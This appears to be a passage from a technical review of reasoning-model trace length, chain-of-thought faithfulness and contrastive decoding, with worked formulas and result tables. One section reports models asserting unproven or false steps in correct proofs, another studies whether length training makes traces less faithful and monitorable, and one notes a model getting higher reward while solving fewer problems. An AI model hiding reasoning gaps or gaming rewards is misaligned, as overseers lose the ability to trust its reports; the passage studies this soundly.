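A reasoning model's accuracy usually rises with trace length up to a point and then falls. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found this pattern in DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, and *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, lists several other studies that found it. According to the survey, models tend to write too much on simple problems and too little on complex ones.

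*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several traces for the same question. On maths benchmarks, the shortest trace was on average 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points more accurate than a random one, depending on the model and benchmark. The longest was 5.4 to 18.8 points less accurate across all benchmarks. But the shortest trace isn't always the best. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), a model distilled from R1 did better with somewhat longer traces, while another model did best with its shortest ones on MATH, a set of competition problems.

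The best length depends on both the problem and the model. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) found that the best length rose steadily for Qwen2.5-7B from GSM8K through the five difficulty levels of MATH, and that stronger models settled on shorter chains. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) predicts the same effect of model capability from theory. We would expect this effect if stronger models can do more calculation between written steps.

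This doesn't mean that leaving out steps makes a model more accurate. A trace may be long because the model made an error and kept trying to recover, even when other traces for the same question were short. A long trace can also lack an essential step. But most traces contain many steps that could be removed. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) estimates that 49.0% of steps are removable or in an inefficient order, while checking and exploring account for only 6.6%.

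### Unsupported jumps in correct solutions

Reasoning models can write long traces and still omit the central part of an argument. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for such omissions in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. In one problem, the task is to find every positive integer n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed that n = 1 works, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, and then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n ≥ 2. The answer, n = 1, is correct, but the model did not prove that larger values of n are impossible.

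Arcuschin and colleagues used 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess and kept only the solutions with correct answers. A language model identified the steps each solution relied on and answered eight yes-or-no questions about each, including whether it made an obviously invalid deduction and whether the solution ever admitted this. A person then reviewed every step that met all the criteria. The table shows how many correct solutions had at least one confirmed shortcut.

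| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 13 of 69 (19%) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking: 5 of 114 (4%) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3: 3 of 81 (4%) | DeepSeek-R1: 2 of 172 (1%) |
| Alibaba | Qwen 72B: 10 of 41 (24%) | QwQ 32B Preview: 1 of 115 (1%) |

The paper reports rates of 8.7% for Qwen 72B and 2.4% for QwQ, but these match its counts only if each rate was calculated with the other model's total. Correcting the rates widens the gap between ordinary and reasoning models. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may behave differently.

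The rates also depend heavily on the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced the original judge, it flagged 23% of the correct solutions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking and 10% of R1's. Nobody seems to have reviewed these flags, so some are probably mistaken. The two judges agreed on 98.3% of steps, but this is weak evidence that they agree about shortcuts, because the vast majority of steps are unremarkable. With both judges, reasoning models had fewer shortcuts than ordinary models from the same developer.

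Some shortcuts are false statements rather than skipped steps. In another solution, Qwen 72B falsely claimed that two numbers were roots of unity, though it also claimed to have tested a value without showing the test. The models could often identify faulty steps. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged its own steps in a separate conversation, it called 17 of the 21 confirmed faulty steps illogical, compared with about 7% of its other steps.

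The main count includes only correct answers, so it can make shortcuts look harmless. Arcuschin and colleagues also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt each of the 13 problems with confirmed shortcuts two more times. Of the 26 new solutions, 17 contained a shortcut, and only 5 of those had the right answer. Of the 9 without a shortcut, 8 were correct. The sample is small, but it suggests that on hard problems, shortcuts usually accompany wrong answers.

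### Does training for shorter traces remove needed steps?

Long traces take a lot of compute, so developers often train reasoning models to write less. The simplest method subtracts a penalty for each token from the reward for a correct answer. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tried this on Llama-3.2-1B, with a penalty of 0.005 per token. The average GSM8K solution shrank from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%.

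The size of the penalty explains this result. Using 49 fewer tokens raises the reward by 0.245, while losing 18.3 percentage points of accuracy lowers it by only 0.183 on average, so the model received a higher reward despite solving fewer problems. These chains were also already short and probably contained little that could be cut without harm. *PACE* (2026) notes that length penalties often shorten the output but reduce performance.

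A penalty on the whole trace applies equally to necessary and redundant steps. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) therefore estimates how much each step raises the model's probability of the correct answer, and penalizes the steps that contribute least. Traces became 64.3% shorter on average, and accuracy rose by 5.7%. The method may wrongly penalize a step that prepares for a later one but doesn't raise the probability by itself.

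Much of what such training removes seems dispensable. The method in *TRiMS* (2026) shortened the average trace on the 2024 AIME from 125 steps to 51 without a loss of accuracy. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" became much less common, which suggests that the model mainly cut hesitation and backtracking.

But *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (2025) found that its training occasionally removed useful steps and turned correct answers into wrong ones, even though accuracy improved overall. The trained model also moved calculations from the trace to the final answer, so anyone who checked only the trace would think the model had skipped them.

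In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested whether shorter traces still explain a model's decisions. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with three kinds of pressure to shorten their traces. Other models then tried to predict each trained model's answers to similar questions, with and without its trace. A trace scored higher for faithfulness the more it improved these predictions.

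Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. However, one method made Qwen3-8B's traces 65% shorter and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%. Changes in the score correlated more strongly with changes in the model's consistency (0.87), meaning how often it gives the same answer when asked again, than with changes in trace length (0.46). Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from less predictable answers rather than from information missing from the trace.

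In their clearest example, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes from patient records. Before the training, it answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others. After one form of length training, it answered yes in 91% of samples for diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic levels and a quarter for normal levels. Its traces still named prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer reliably followed from that.

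## How does contrastive decoding work?

Contrastive decoding chooses each token by comparing a model's predictions with those of a weaker model given the same text. It does not change the model's training or prompt. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Contrastive Decoding* to make machine-written articles and stories less repetitive, and O'Brien and Lewis adapted it for chains of thought in 2023.

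### Subtracting a weaker model's predictions

The most probable text under a language model is often dull. When Li and colleagues scored continuations of Wikipedia articles, the strong model gave repetitive text an average log-probability of −0.79 per token and the original human text −3.20. These are probabilities of about 45% and 4% per token, so a rule that picks the most probable text will pick the repetitive one.

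A weaker model also assigns high probability to repetitive text. Li and colleagues call the strong model the expert and the weak one the amateur. When they subtracted the amateur's log-probabilities from the expert's, the order reversed, and the human text scored 0.62 per token against 0.21 for the repetitive text. The subtraction removes much of what any model would predict and leaves what the expert has learned that the amateur hasn't.

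In the paper's main example, the text has already mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii. The expert assigns both words a high probability, so greedy decoding repeats them. The expert assigns the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1, but contrastive decoding chooses it because the amateur assigns it a far lower probability.

The method relies on weaker models having the same faults as stronger ones, but to a greater degree. Li and colleagues found that with greedy decoding, the repetition rate for four-token sequences was 71% for GPT-2 XL and 40% for the much larger GPT-3. They also compare the amateur to a poorly informed listener, who learns little from text they could have predicted. O'Brien and Lewis similarly argue that copied text adds no new information to a problem.

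### The algorithm

The version for chains of thought has two steps. The first removes every token whose expert probability is less than α times that of the expert's most probable token. A token i stays only if

p_e(i) ≥ α · max_j p_e(j)

The second step combines the expert's logit s_e and the amateur's logit s_a for each remaining token:

s_CD(i) = (1 + β) s_e(i) − β s_a(i)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and the amateur has no effect when β is zero. O'Brien and Lewis normally used α = 0.1 and β = 0.5. They picked tokens from the new scores by greedy decoding, or by sampling when they wanted several chains for self-consistency.

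The same score can be written as s_e + β(s_e − s_a), the expert's logit plus β times its lead over the amateur's. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu et al., 2026), a survey of decoding methods, gives this form as its general definition of contrastive decoding. Like some other papers, it uses α rather than β for the strength of the penalty, so readers need to check what each symbol means before comparing settings across papers.

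To see what the formula does to probabilities, note that a logit is the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant that is the same for every token. Substituting this for both models gives

s_CD(i) = log p_e(i) + β log(p_e(i) / p_a(i)) + constant

The constant disappears when the scores become probabilities, so for the tokens that remain,

p_CD(i) ∝ p_e(i) · (p_e(i) / p_a(i))^β

Contrastive decoding multiplies the probability the expert gives each token by a correction. The correction is above 1 if the expert gives the token a higher probability than the amateur does, and below 1 if it gives a lower one.

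Li and colleagues' original score is the ratio p_e / p_a, without the first factor. As β grows, the ratio matters more, and in the limit the highest-ranked token is the one with the largest ratio, as in the original. O'Brien and Lewis found that weighting the two models equally, as the ratio does, worked worse than giving the amateur less weight.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has just worked out an intermediate result and can either start copying a phrase from the question or start a new calculation. This example uses β = 0.5, α = 0.1 and the invented probabilities below. Tokens not listed are too improbable to pass the cut-off.

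| Next token | Expert | Amateur | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts a copied phrase | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Starts a new calculation | 0.35 | 0.10 | 3.5 | 0.65 |
| Rare, unrelated word | 0.002 | 0.00001 | 200 | removed |

The copying token's weight is 0.45 × √0.75 = 0.39, and the reasoning token's is 0.35 × √3.5 = 0.65. Greedy decoding from the expert alone would pick the copying token, but with the contrastive scores it would pick the reasoning token and start the calculation. With sampling, the reasoning token's share of the two tokens' combined weight rises from 44% to 63%, so the model would still copy more than a third of the time.

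The cut-off here is 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045, which removes the rare word. Without the cut-off, the word still wouldn't rank first at β = 0.5, because its weight would be only 0.03. It would rank first at any β above about 1.28, and also under the original score, by 200 to 3.5. Sampling needs the cut-off even at β = 0.5, because the rare word's share of the three tokens would otherwise rise from 0.25% to 2.6%, and a real vocabulary contains thousands of rare words.

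In Li and colleagues' Honolulu example, the token "NetMessage" had an expert probability of 3 in a billion, but its amateur probability was so much lower that it had the highest ratio of any token. When they removed the cut-off, the output became unreadable. Its score on MAUVE, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely generated text resembles human text, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

The cut-off also prevents errors on easy tokens. After "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its ratio was close to 1, and many bad continuations had higher ratios. None of them had a tenth of the probability of "orn", so the cut-off left only the correct token. In general, with α = 0.1, the amateur can't change the choice if the expert gives one token a probability above about 91%.

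The expert and amateur models often agree on the next token. *LightReasoner* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained for mathematics, the experts, with a small general-purpose model, the amateur, on GSM8K. It measured disagreement as the average of log(p_e / p_a), weighted by the expert's probabilities, where p_e and p_a are the probabilities the expert and amateur give each possible next token. Disagreement was below 0.1 for 60% of tokens and above 0.4 for only 20%, with peaks at arithmetic operations and logical transitions. The contrast therefore has most of its effect at a few points in a chain.

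### Choosing the strength of the penalty

O'Brien and Lewis tried several values of β on GSM8K with four sizes of LLaMA, Meta's 2023 model family, as the expert. The amateur was a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same architecture and training data.

| Penalty | 7B expert | 13B expert | 30B expert | 65B expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 10.7% | 17.0% | 35.2% | 51.0% |
| β = 0.25 | 11.5% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 57.7% |
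| β = 0.5 | 13.6% | 22.9% | 43.4% | 56.8% |
| β = 1 | 11.0% | 20.4% | 42.0% | 44.6% |

A moderate penalty helped at every size, but with β = 1 the largest expert did worse than with no amateur. Under the formula, the penalty strengthens quickly as β rises. To overtake the expert's first choice, a token half as probable needs an expert-to-amateur probability ratio 16 times higher at β = 0.25, 4 times higher at 0.5, and twice as high at 1. Small differences in the table mean little, since another table in the paper gives 14.3% instead of 13.6% for the 7B expert at β = 0.5. The value of α mattered less as long as β stayed below 1, which fits the worked example.

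One theory explains why the largest expert suffered most at β = 1. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, describe the method as an estimate of what a larger model would predict. Suppose each token's logit changes in a straight line with the logarithm of model size. Going from the amateur to the expert changes the logit by s_e − s_a, and adding β times this change continues the line by β times the same distance. In O'Brien and Lewis's notation, the result is the logit of a hypothetical model of size

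N_H = N_e · (N_e / N_a)^β

where N_e and N_a are the sizes of the expert and the amateur. For LLaMA-65B and the 1.5B amateur, this gives about 430 billion parameters at β = 0.5 and 2.8 trillion at β = 1. For the 7B expert, it gives only about 33 billion at β = 1. A straight line is less likely to hold over the longer distance, and Chang and colleagues suspect that it often fails on some tasks, which would explain why the best setting varies.

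### What makes a good amateur

In the simplest form, the two models must share a vocabulary, because the formula subtracts their scores token by token. Li and colleagues used the smallest model in the expert's family as the amateur and found that text improved as the difference in size grew. O'Brien and Lewis also found that a small amateur worked better than a large one, but their results suggest that size isn't the only factor. The table gives GSM8K accuracy for LLaMA-65B with different amateurs, all at β = 0.5.

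| Amateur | Training text seen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.0% |
| 1.5B | full training | 56.8% |
| 7B, early checkpoint | 130 billion tokens | 57.0% |
| 7B, later checkpoint | 300 billion tokens | 56.8% |
| 7B, fully trained | 1.3 trillion tokens | 49.9% |

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. The 7B model helped when it was 10% or 23% of the way through training, but not when it was fully trained. O'Brien and Lewis conclude that the fully trained model harms performance, although the loss in this comparison is only about a dozen problems. They caution that results with early checkpoints may depend on the order of the training data.

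Using an early checkpoint as the amateur emphasizes what the model learns later in training. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) similarly uses a model's pre-trained version as the amateur and its post-trained version as the expert to isolate the ability to follow instructions. *LightReasoner*, which trains the expert on contrastive scores instead of using them for decoding, also found that the benefit shrank as the difference in mathematical skill between the expert and the amateur narrowed.

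An amateur can also be too weak. When Li and colleagues used a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, the MAUVE score was only 0.73. They explain that such a model makes too many errors of its own to help identify the expert's. Raising the amateur's temperature flattens its probabilities until repetition carries almost no penalty, while lowering it concentrates the penalty on the tokens the amateur rates most likely. Temperatures between 0.5 and 1 worked well.

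It is less certain whether the models should come from the same family. Chang and colleagues warn that an amateur trained on different text can introduce a bias, because the subtraction reverses the amateur's tendencies. If the amateur mentions one of two politicians unusually often, the contrastive scores will favour the other. However, Li and colleagues got good results with GPT-J as the expert and GPT-2 small as the amateur, which share a vocabulary but had different developers and training data.

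O'Brien and Lewis also used the expert itself as the amateur by prompting it with wrong GSM8K solutions from the 7B model. This "negative prompting" raised LLaMA-65B's accuracy only from 51.0% to 52.0%. Combining it with the small amateur gave 54.7%, less than the small amateur achieved alone.

The badly prompted model was probably too good to be a useful amateur. On its own, it still solved 41.3% of the problems, compared with 13.5% when its prompt contained no chains of thought. This agrees with the earlier finding that exemplars with invalid reasoning lower accuracy only moderately.

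### Computing cost

O'Brien and Lewis estimate that contrastive decoding adds 3.25% to the computation for LLaMA-65B. Generating each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the 1.5B amateur adds 1.5 / 65.2, or 2.3%. The rest comes from slightly longer chains, which averaged 217.2 characters instead of 215.2. Self-consistency takes far more computation because it generates many full chains. Negative prompting would roughly double the computation because the second prompt requires another pass through the expert.

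The extra time can be much greater than this estimate, which counts operations. In *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) timed the method with an 8B Llama model as the expert and a 1B model as the amateur. The amateur had about an eighth of the expert's parameters but took more than half as long per token (3.83 milliseconds, compared with 6.95). On GSM8K, ordinary decoding was 1.27 times as fast as contrastive decoding.

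Their own method speeds up contrastive decoding through speculative decoding, in which a small draft model imitates the expert and the amateur only helps to check the draft model's guesses. This made contrastive decoding 1.65 to 1.95 times faster on average without changing the distribution of its output. In a test on GSM8K, the method was faster than ordinary decoding without a draft model, but ordinary decoding with the same draft model was almost 1.5 times as fast as the method.

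### When the method wouldn't reduce copying

In the worked example, the copied token is more probable under the amateur than under the expert. In real chains, the expert's lead over the amateur only has to be smaller for copying than for the correct inference. Li and colleagues' repetitive Wikipedia text had a positive score, meaning the expert gave it a higher probability than the amateur did, but the expert's lead was larger for the human text. O'Brien and Lewis didn't test this condition directly, because they measured copying in the finished chains and did not report the two models' probabilities for copied tokens.

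An amateur that is bad at copying would reverse the effect. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues gave the amateur only the last token of the prompt, to keep the generated text connected to the prompt. Such an amateur can't predict a phrase from earlier in the prompt, so the subtraction makes copying that phrase more likely. A small model given a very long prompt could have the same effect if it can't find the relevant passage.

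If the two models copy about equally, the penalty will have little effect. On the shortest prompts in Fang and colleagues' study, Qwen3.5-9B copied only slightly more than the stronger Qwen-3.5-Plus. That comparison uses whole traces rather than token probabilities, but it suggests that a weaker reasoning model doesn't always copy much more than a stronger one.

Because of the cut-off, contrastive decoding is more likely to prevent a copied passage from starting than to stop one that is well under way. Once a model has copied the first few words of a sentence, it may give the next word a probability above 91%. The cut-off then removes every other token, so the amateur can't affect the choice. Contrastive decoding may also be unreliable after an earlier mistake. *LightReasoner* warns that two models following the same wrong path can still disagree strongly, and the contrast may then strengthen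 an error.

Finally, the method can penalize copying that the solution needs. Chang and colleagues call its tendency to reject answers that both models find highly probable "obvious blindness". In their example, the clues describe bees, but contrastive decoding ranks "invertebrates" higher because only the expert gives that rarer answer much probability. They note that the cut-off reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Li and colleagues found that subtracting a small model also made summaries worse. They attribute this to the fact that both models' most probable summaries were already good.

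The same could happen with the grocery bill, where the smaller PaLM model needed to copy the $4 tip from the question. Suppose the word that starts the sentence about the tip has a probability of 0.50 under the expert and 0.60 under the amateur, while a word that ends the solution has a probability of 0.20 under the expert and 0.02 under the amateur. With β = 0.5, the first word gets a weight of 0.46 and the second gets 0.63, so contrastive decoding would leave out the tip, which the expert alone would have included.

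## Does contrastive decoding reduce copying and skipped steps?

O'Brien and Lewis report that contrastive decoding reduced both copying and skipped steps. To measure copying, they compared about 26,000 chains of thought with a matching set from ordinary sampling, so the difference in wording is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in skipped steps was two problems in a sample of 100, which chance could easily produce. They suggest both findings partly explain why the method made LLaMA better at word problems. That improvement was clear in 2023, but a later study found much smaller gains in instruction-tuned models.

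### Accuracy in the 2023 experiments

Contrastive decoding raised LLaMA-65B's accuracy on GSM8K from 51.0% with greedy decoding to 56.8%. With self-consistency over 20 chains, it raised accuracy from 68.0% to 74.0%. The released test set has 1,319 problems, so each difference has a standard error of just under two points if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. Both gains are about three times that size and very unlikely to be due to chance. They put LLaMA-65B level with PaLM 540B, which has eight times as many parameters.

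Results on other tasks were less consistent. The table gives LLaMA-65B's scores with a single answer per question.

| Task | Type | Standard | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | word problems | 51.0% | 56.8% |
| ASDiv | word problems | 67.2% | 71.9% |
| AQuA | multiple-choice algebra | 33.3% | 36.9% |
| SVAMP | word problems | 69.1% | 67.8% |
| MATH | competition problems | 10.6% | 10.3% |
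| CommonsenseQA | commonsense | 77.5% | 77.1% |
| StrategyQA | commonsense | 69.5% | 71.5% |
| OpenBookQA | factual recall | 60.0% | 57.8% |
| TriviaQA | factual recall | 72.2% | 69.9% |

On MATH, contrastive decoding improved only the 30B model, by 1.2 points. O'Brien and Lewis conjecture that the method can't help with problems far beyond the expert's ability. On CommonsenseQA, it lowered the smaller experts' scores by 1.9 to 3.6 points. The losses on factual recall are small. TriviaQA's answer key is incomplete, and when O'Brien and Lewis checked 100 answers marked wrong from each method, about half were right. The gap is almost unchanged in their corrected estimates, which are 85.8% for standard decoding and 83.7% for contrastive decoding.

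O'Brien and Lewis also removed the reasoning from the GSM8K exemplars, so that the model answered directly. Scores dropped with both methods, and contrastive decoding no longer gave a consistent improvement. This suggests that the method works by changing the chain, so its effects on copying and skipped steps might explain the improvement. But they suggest that, without a chain, the problems may be too hard for both the expert and the amateur, leaving little difference between them for contrastive decoding to use.

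### Less copying than ordinary sampling

The copying comparison uses chains from the voting experiment, roughly 20 per problem from each method. O'Brien and Lewis also plotted n-gram overlap with the question, which, like token overlap, was lower with contrastive decoding. The two methods' chains were otherwise similar in form.

| | Ordinary sampling | Contrastive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 44.6% | 51.1% |
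| Answers in the expected format | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| Average length in characters | 215.2 | 217.2 |

The contrastive chains shared fewer words with the question even though they were slightly longer, so length doesn't explain the difference. Both kinds of chain also followed the exemplars' format about equally often, which rules out format as an explanation.

This comparison does not establish the claim in the paper's introduction that contrastive decoding copies less than greedy decoding, because both methods used sampling to generate the 26,000 chains. The paper does not compare overlap for greedy chains, even though its main accuracy results come from greedy decoding.

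Besides the amateur, contrastive decoding uses the cut-off for improbable tokens, which the other sampling method lacks. When O'Brien and Lewis kept the cut-off but turned off the amateur, a single sampled chain became more accurate, although voting over many chains brought no benefit. Some of the rise from 44.6% to 51.1% therefore probably comes from the cut-off. The expert alone achieves almost exactly 51.1% with greedy decoding.

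*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) found a similar problem in models that describe images. With ordinary sampling, 31.2% of Qwen2.5-VL's captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture. A contrastive method reduced this to 28.8%, but plain greedy decoding reduced it to 22.8%. The paper concludes that the reported benefit of contrastive methods comes from moving the output closer to greedy decoding. This can't explain LLaMA's rise from 51.0% to 56.8% on GSM8K, where both methods were greedy, but it does mean that comparisons against sampling may overstate the benefit of contrastive decoding.

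It is less obvious that the cut-off would reduce copying. In the echo experiments by Okulska and colleagues, greedy decoding usually led to more copying than sampling. The cut-off moves sampling closer to greedy decoding, so it might increase the overlap. However, their prompts were not word problems. Measuring overlap in chains sampled with the cut-off alone would show whether it reduces copying.

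### Do correct chains simply copy less?

The contrastive set contains more correct chains. If correct chains copy less under either method, the average overlap would fall even if contrastive decoding had no direct effect on copying. We can work out how large this effect could be. Let O_wrong and O_correct be the average overlap of wrong and correct chains, and suppose that both are the same for the two methods. The share of correct chains rises by 6.5 percentage points, so

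fall in average overlap = 0.065 × (O_wrong − O_correct)

If wrong chains had an overlap of 30% and correct ones 20%, the increase in the share of correct answers would lower the average overlap by only 0.65 percentage points. This increase can therefore explain a slight drop in copying but not a substantial one.

Correct chains may not copy less than wrong ones on GSM8K. A correct solution has to name the quantities it uses, and Hao and colleagues found higher accuracy in traces that restated the question. Fang and colleagues found the strong link between heavy copying and wrong answers on much longer prompts. If correct GSM8K chains copy more than wrong ones, the extra correct answers from contrastive decoding would have raised the average overlap and hidden part of the method's effect on copying.

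A better comparison could use the existing data, which include about 20 chains per problem from each method. It would compare correct contrastive chains with correct ordinary chains for the same problem, and wrong chains with wrong chains. If the contrastive chains still overlapped less with the question in both groups, the method itself would be changing how much the model copies. If the difference disappeared, it would have come from the mix of right and wrong answers.

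Overlap could also fall because the chain rewords the question rather than restating less of it. Contrastive decoding favours words that the amateur model gives a low probability, and the amateur may well give the question's words a high one. A chain with "the courier gets $4" instead of "a $4.00 tip" has less overlap but contains the same information.

O'Brien and Lewis's ROSCOE results fit this reading. They found no significant difference in any score between greedy chains with and without contrastive decoding. If the model were restating much less of the question, the scores that reward closeness to the question should have fallen. But the scores are coarse, and the overlap results come from sampled chains, so the two tests may not measure the same behaviour.

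The evidence supports only O'Brien and Lewis's cautious claim that the reduction in copying and the improvement "may be related." To test whether less copying causes the improvement, researchers could switch off the amateur's penalty wherever the expert's preferred token continues a phrase from the question. The model would then be as free to copy as it is without contrastive decoding. If it still gained nearly six points on GSM8K, the reduction in copying would be a side effect.

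### Missing steps in 100 problems

O'Brien and Lewis read the answers to 100 randomly chosen GSM8K problems and assigned each wrong answer one main cause. They added "degeneration", meaning excessive repetition, to the categories that Wang, Min and colleagues had used. The two right-hand columns below are calculated from their counts.

| Main cause | Standard | Contrastive | Standard error of the difference | Lowest possible p-value |
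|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 22 | 20 | 5.8 | 0.5 |
| Misunderstanding | 24 | 21 | 5.9 | 0.25 |
| Arithmetic | 4 | 8 | 3.3 | 0.125 |
| Degeneration | 4 | 3 | 2.6 | 1 |
| All errors | 54 | 52 | 7.1 | 0.5 |

The standard errors treat the two sets of answers as independent. For missing steps, the calculation is

√(0.22 × 0.78 / 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 100) = 0.058

or 5.8 problems in 100. The observed difference is two. A 95% interval runs from about 13 fewer missing-step errors to 9 more, so the data are compatible with a large improvement, no effect or a moderate deterioration.

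This calculation may be too pessimistic, because both methods seem to have answered the same 100 problems. A paired test uses only the problems where the two methods differ. At best, contrastive decoding removed the missing-step error from two problems and introduced it in none. If each change were equally likely to go either way, both would go the same way half the time, so the p-value is 0.5. Any other pattern of changes with the same totals gives a higher p-value. The rise in arithmetic errors isn't significant either, even if all four changes went the same way.

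Total errors also fell by only two in these 100 problems, compared with almost six per 100 across the whole test set, so the sample leaves out most of the improvement it was meant to explain. Missing steps made up 41% of the errors with standard decoding and 38% with contrastive decoding, so the mix of errors hardly changed.

Giving each answer a single label adds further uncertainty. If the standard chain leaves out a multiplication and the contrastive chain includes it but gets the product wrong, the label changes from a missing step to an arithmetic error, and the answer is still wrong. A few such cases could produce both the drop in missing steps and the rise in arithmetic errors. The published counts don't show whether this happened.

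The same paper tested four sizes of LLaMA on bare multiplication and subtraction problems, and contrastive decoding lowered accuracy slightly at every size, by 0.1 to 0.8 points. The GSM8K gains therefore probably don't come from better calculation. Better understanding of the question and fewer missing steps remain possible explanations, but this test doesn't show how much either contributed.

The ROSCOE result is weak evidence here. Its best score for detecting missing steps without a reference solution was only moderately good on GSM8K, so a small improvement could easily have gone undetected.

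A study with independent samples would need about 6,500 problems per method, five times the size of the GSM8K test set, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 22% to 20%. Using the same problems for both methods or labelling several chains per problem would reduce that number, but 100 single answers were still unlikely to be enough.

### Later models

Three studies from 2024 tried standard contrastive decoding on newer models. The broadest, *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024), compared it with more than a dozen other methods on Llama 2, using both the base models and the chat versions, which Meta had trained to follow instructions. *Distillation Contrastive Decoding* (Phan, Tran and Phan, 2024) and *Unchosen Experts Can Contribute Too* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used it as a baseline for their own methods. The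 latter tested it on Mixtral 8x7B, with the smaller Mistral-7B as the amateur. The GSM8K results were as follows.

| Model | Study | Penalty | Greedy | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Shi and colleagues | best of 5 | 13.9% | 17.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | Shi and colleagues | best of 5 | 28.8% | 33.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | Shi and colleagues | best of 5 | 57.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Phan and colleagues | β = 0.5 | 14.3% | 15.4% |
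| Llama 2 13B | Phan and colleagues | β = 0.5 | 29.4% | 32.8% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Shi and colleagues | best of 5 | 24.8% | 26.5% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | Shi and colleagues | best of 5 | 34.6% | 36.6% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Shi and colleagues | best of 5 | 51.9% | 52.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Shi and colleagues | best of 5 | 61.8% | 62.2% |

The base models' scores confirm the 2023 result, and contrastive decoding was the best method on the 13B and 70B versions. The "best of 5" figures are somewhat inflated, because choosing the best of five penalties for each dataset also selects for luck. With a fixed penalty of 0.5, Phan and colleagues found a gain of only about one point for the 7B model. Tuning also mattered in the Llama 2 comparison, where contrastive decoding's average normalized score on the 7B base model fell by 9.4% when Shi and colleagues used one setting for all tasks instead of the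 best one for each.

In the chat models, the gains range from 0.3 to 2.1 points, and each is within about one standard error of zero. The 2023 paper had already reported a small gain for an instruction-tuned model, FLAN-T5-XXL, which contrastive decoding raised from 16.4% to 17.4% on GSM8K.

Shi and colleagues suggest that decoding methods make less difference to chat models because these models are more confident and repeat themselves less. On GSM8K, the 7B model's average prediction entropy, which measures how spread out its probabilities are, was 1.05 for the base version and 0.27 for the chat version. Confidence seems the better explanation for word problems, because the cut-off more often leaves the amateur no influence when the model is confident. Repetition can't explain much, since only 4 of the 100 standard answers in the 2023 error analysis had degenerated. The base models also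 received eight exemplars in their prompts while the chat models received none, so training may not account for the whole difference.

Contrastive decoding nearly failed on Mixtral. Only one of the five penalties beat greedy decoding, by about six problems out of 1,319, and the other four did worse. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the amateur model, Mistral-7B, whose predictions were very similar to Mixtral's. The two models differed even less on mathematical expressions than on the text as a whole, so the contrast was weaker in the parts of a solution where it mattered most.

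Research on newer models provides little evidence on whether the standard method still helps. Liu and colleagues used it in 2026 with instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models, but measured accuracy mainly to compare their faster version with it. At 81% of positions, the expert's and amateur's probabilities for the chosen token differed by a factor of less than 2.7. With β = 0.5, a difference of that size changes a token's weight by a factor of at most 1.65, which is often too little to change the choice when one token is much more likely than the rest.

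For reasoning models, the closest evidence comes from a variant tested by Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *Thinking by Subtraction*. They replaced the separate amateur with the same model reading a partly blanked-out version of its own reasoning, and applied the penalty only where the model was uncertain. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 67.9% to 71.7%, or nine more correct answers in 240 attempts. They chose their settings on that same competition, and one of the four settings they tried brought no improvement for this model. They didn't compare the variant with standard contrastive decoding.

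None of these studies reports a new measurement of copying or skipped steps. They measure accuracy and speed. Tang and colleagues also count explicit thinking words and record trace length, which fell on AIME problems. A shorter trace could contain less copied text or fewer necessary steps, and length alone doesn't show which.

Both claims about contrastive decoding therefore still depend on LLaMA's short GSM8K chains from 2023. Fang and colleagues found the most harmful copying at 64,000 tokens, and Liu and colleagues list very long contexts among the conditions they did not test.

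## Which other decoding changes have been tried?

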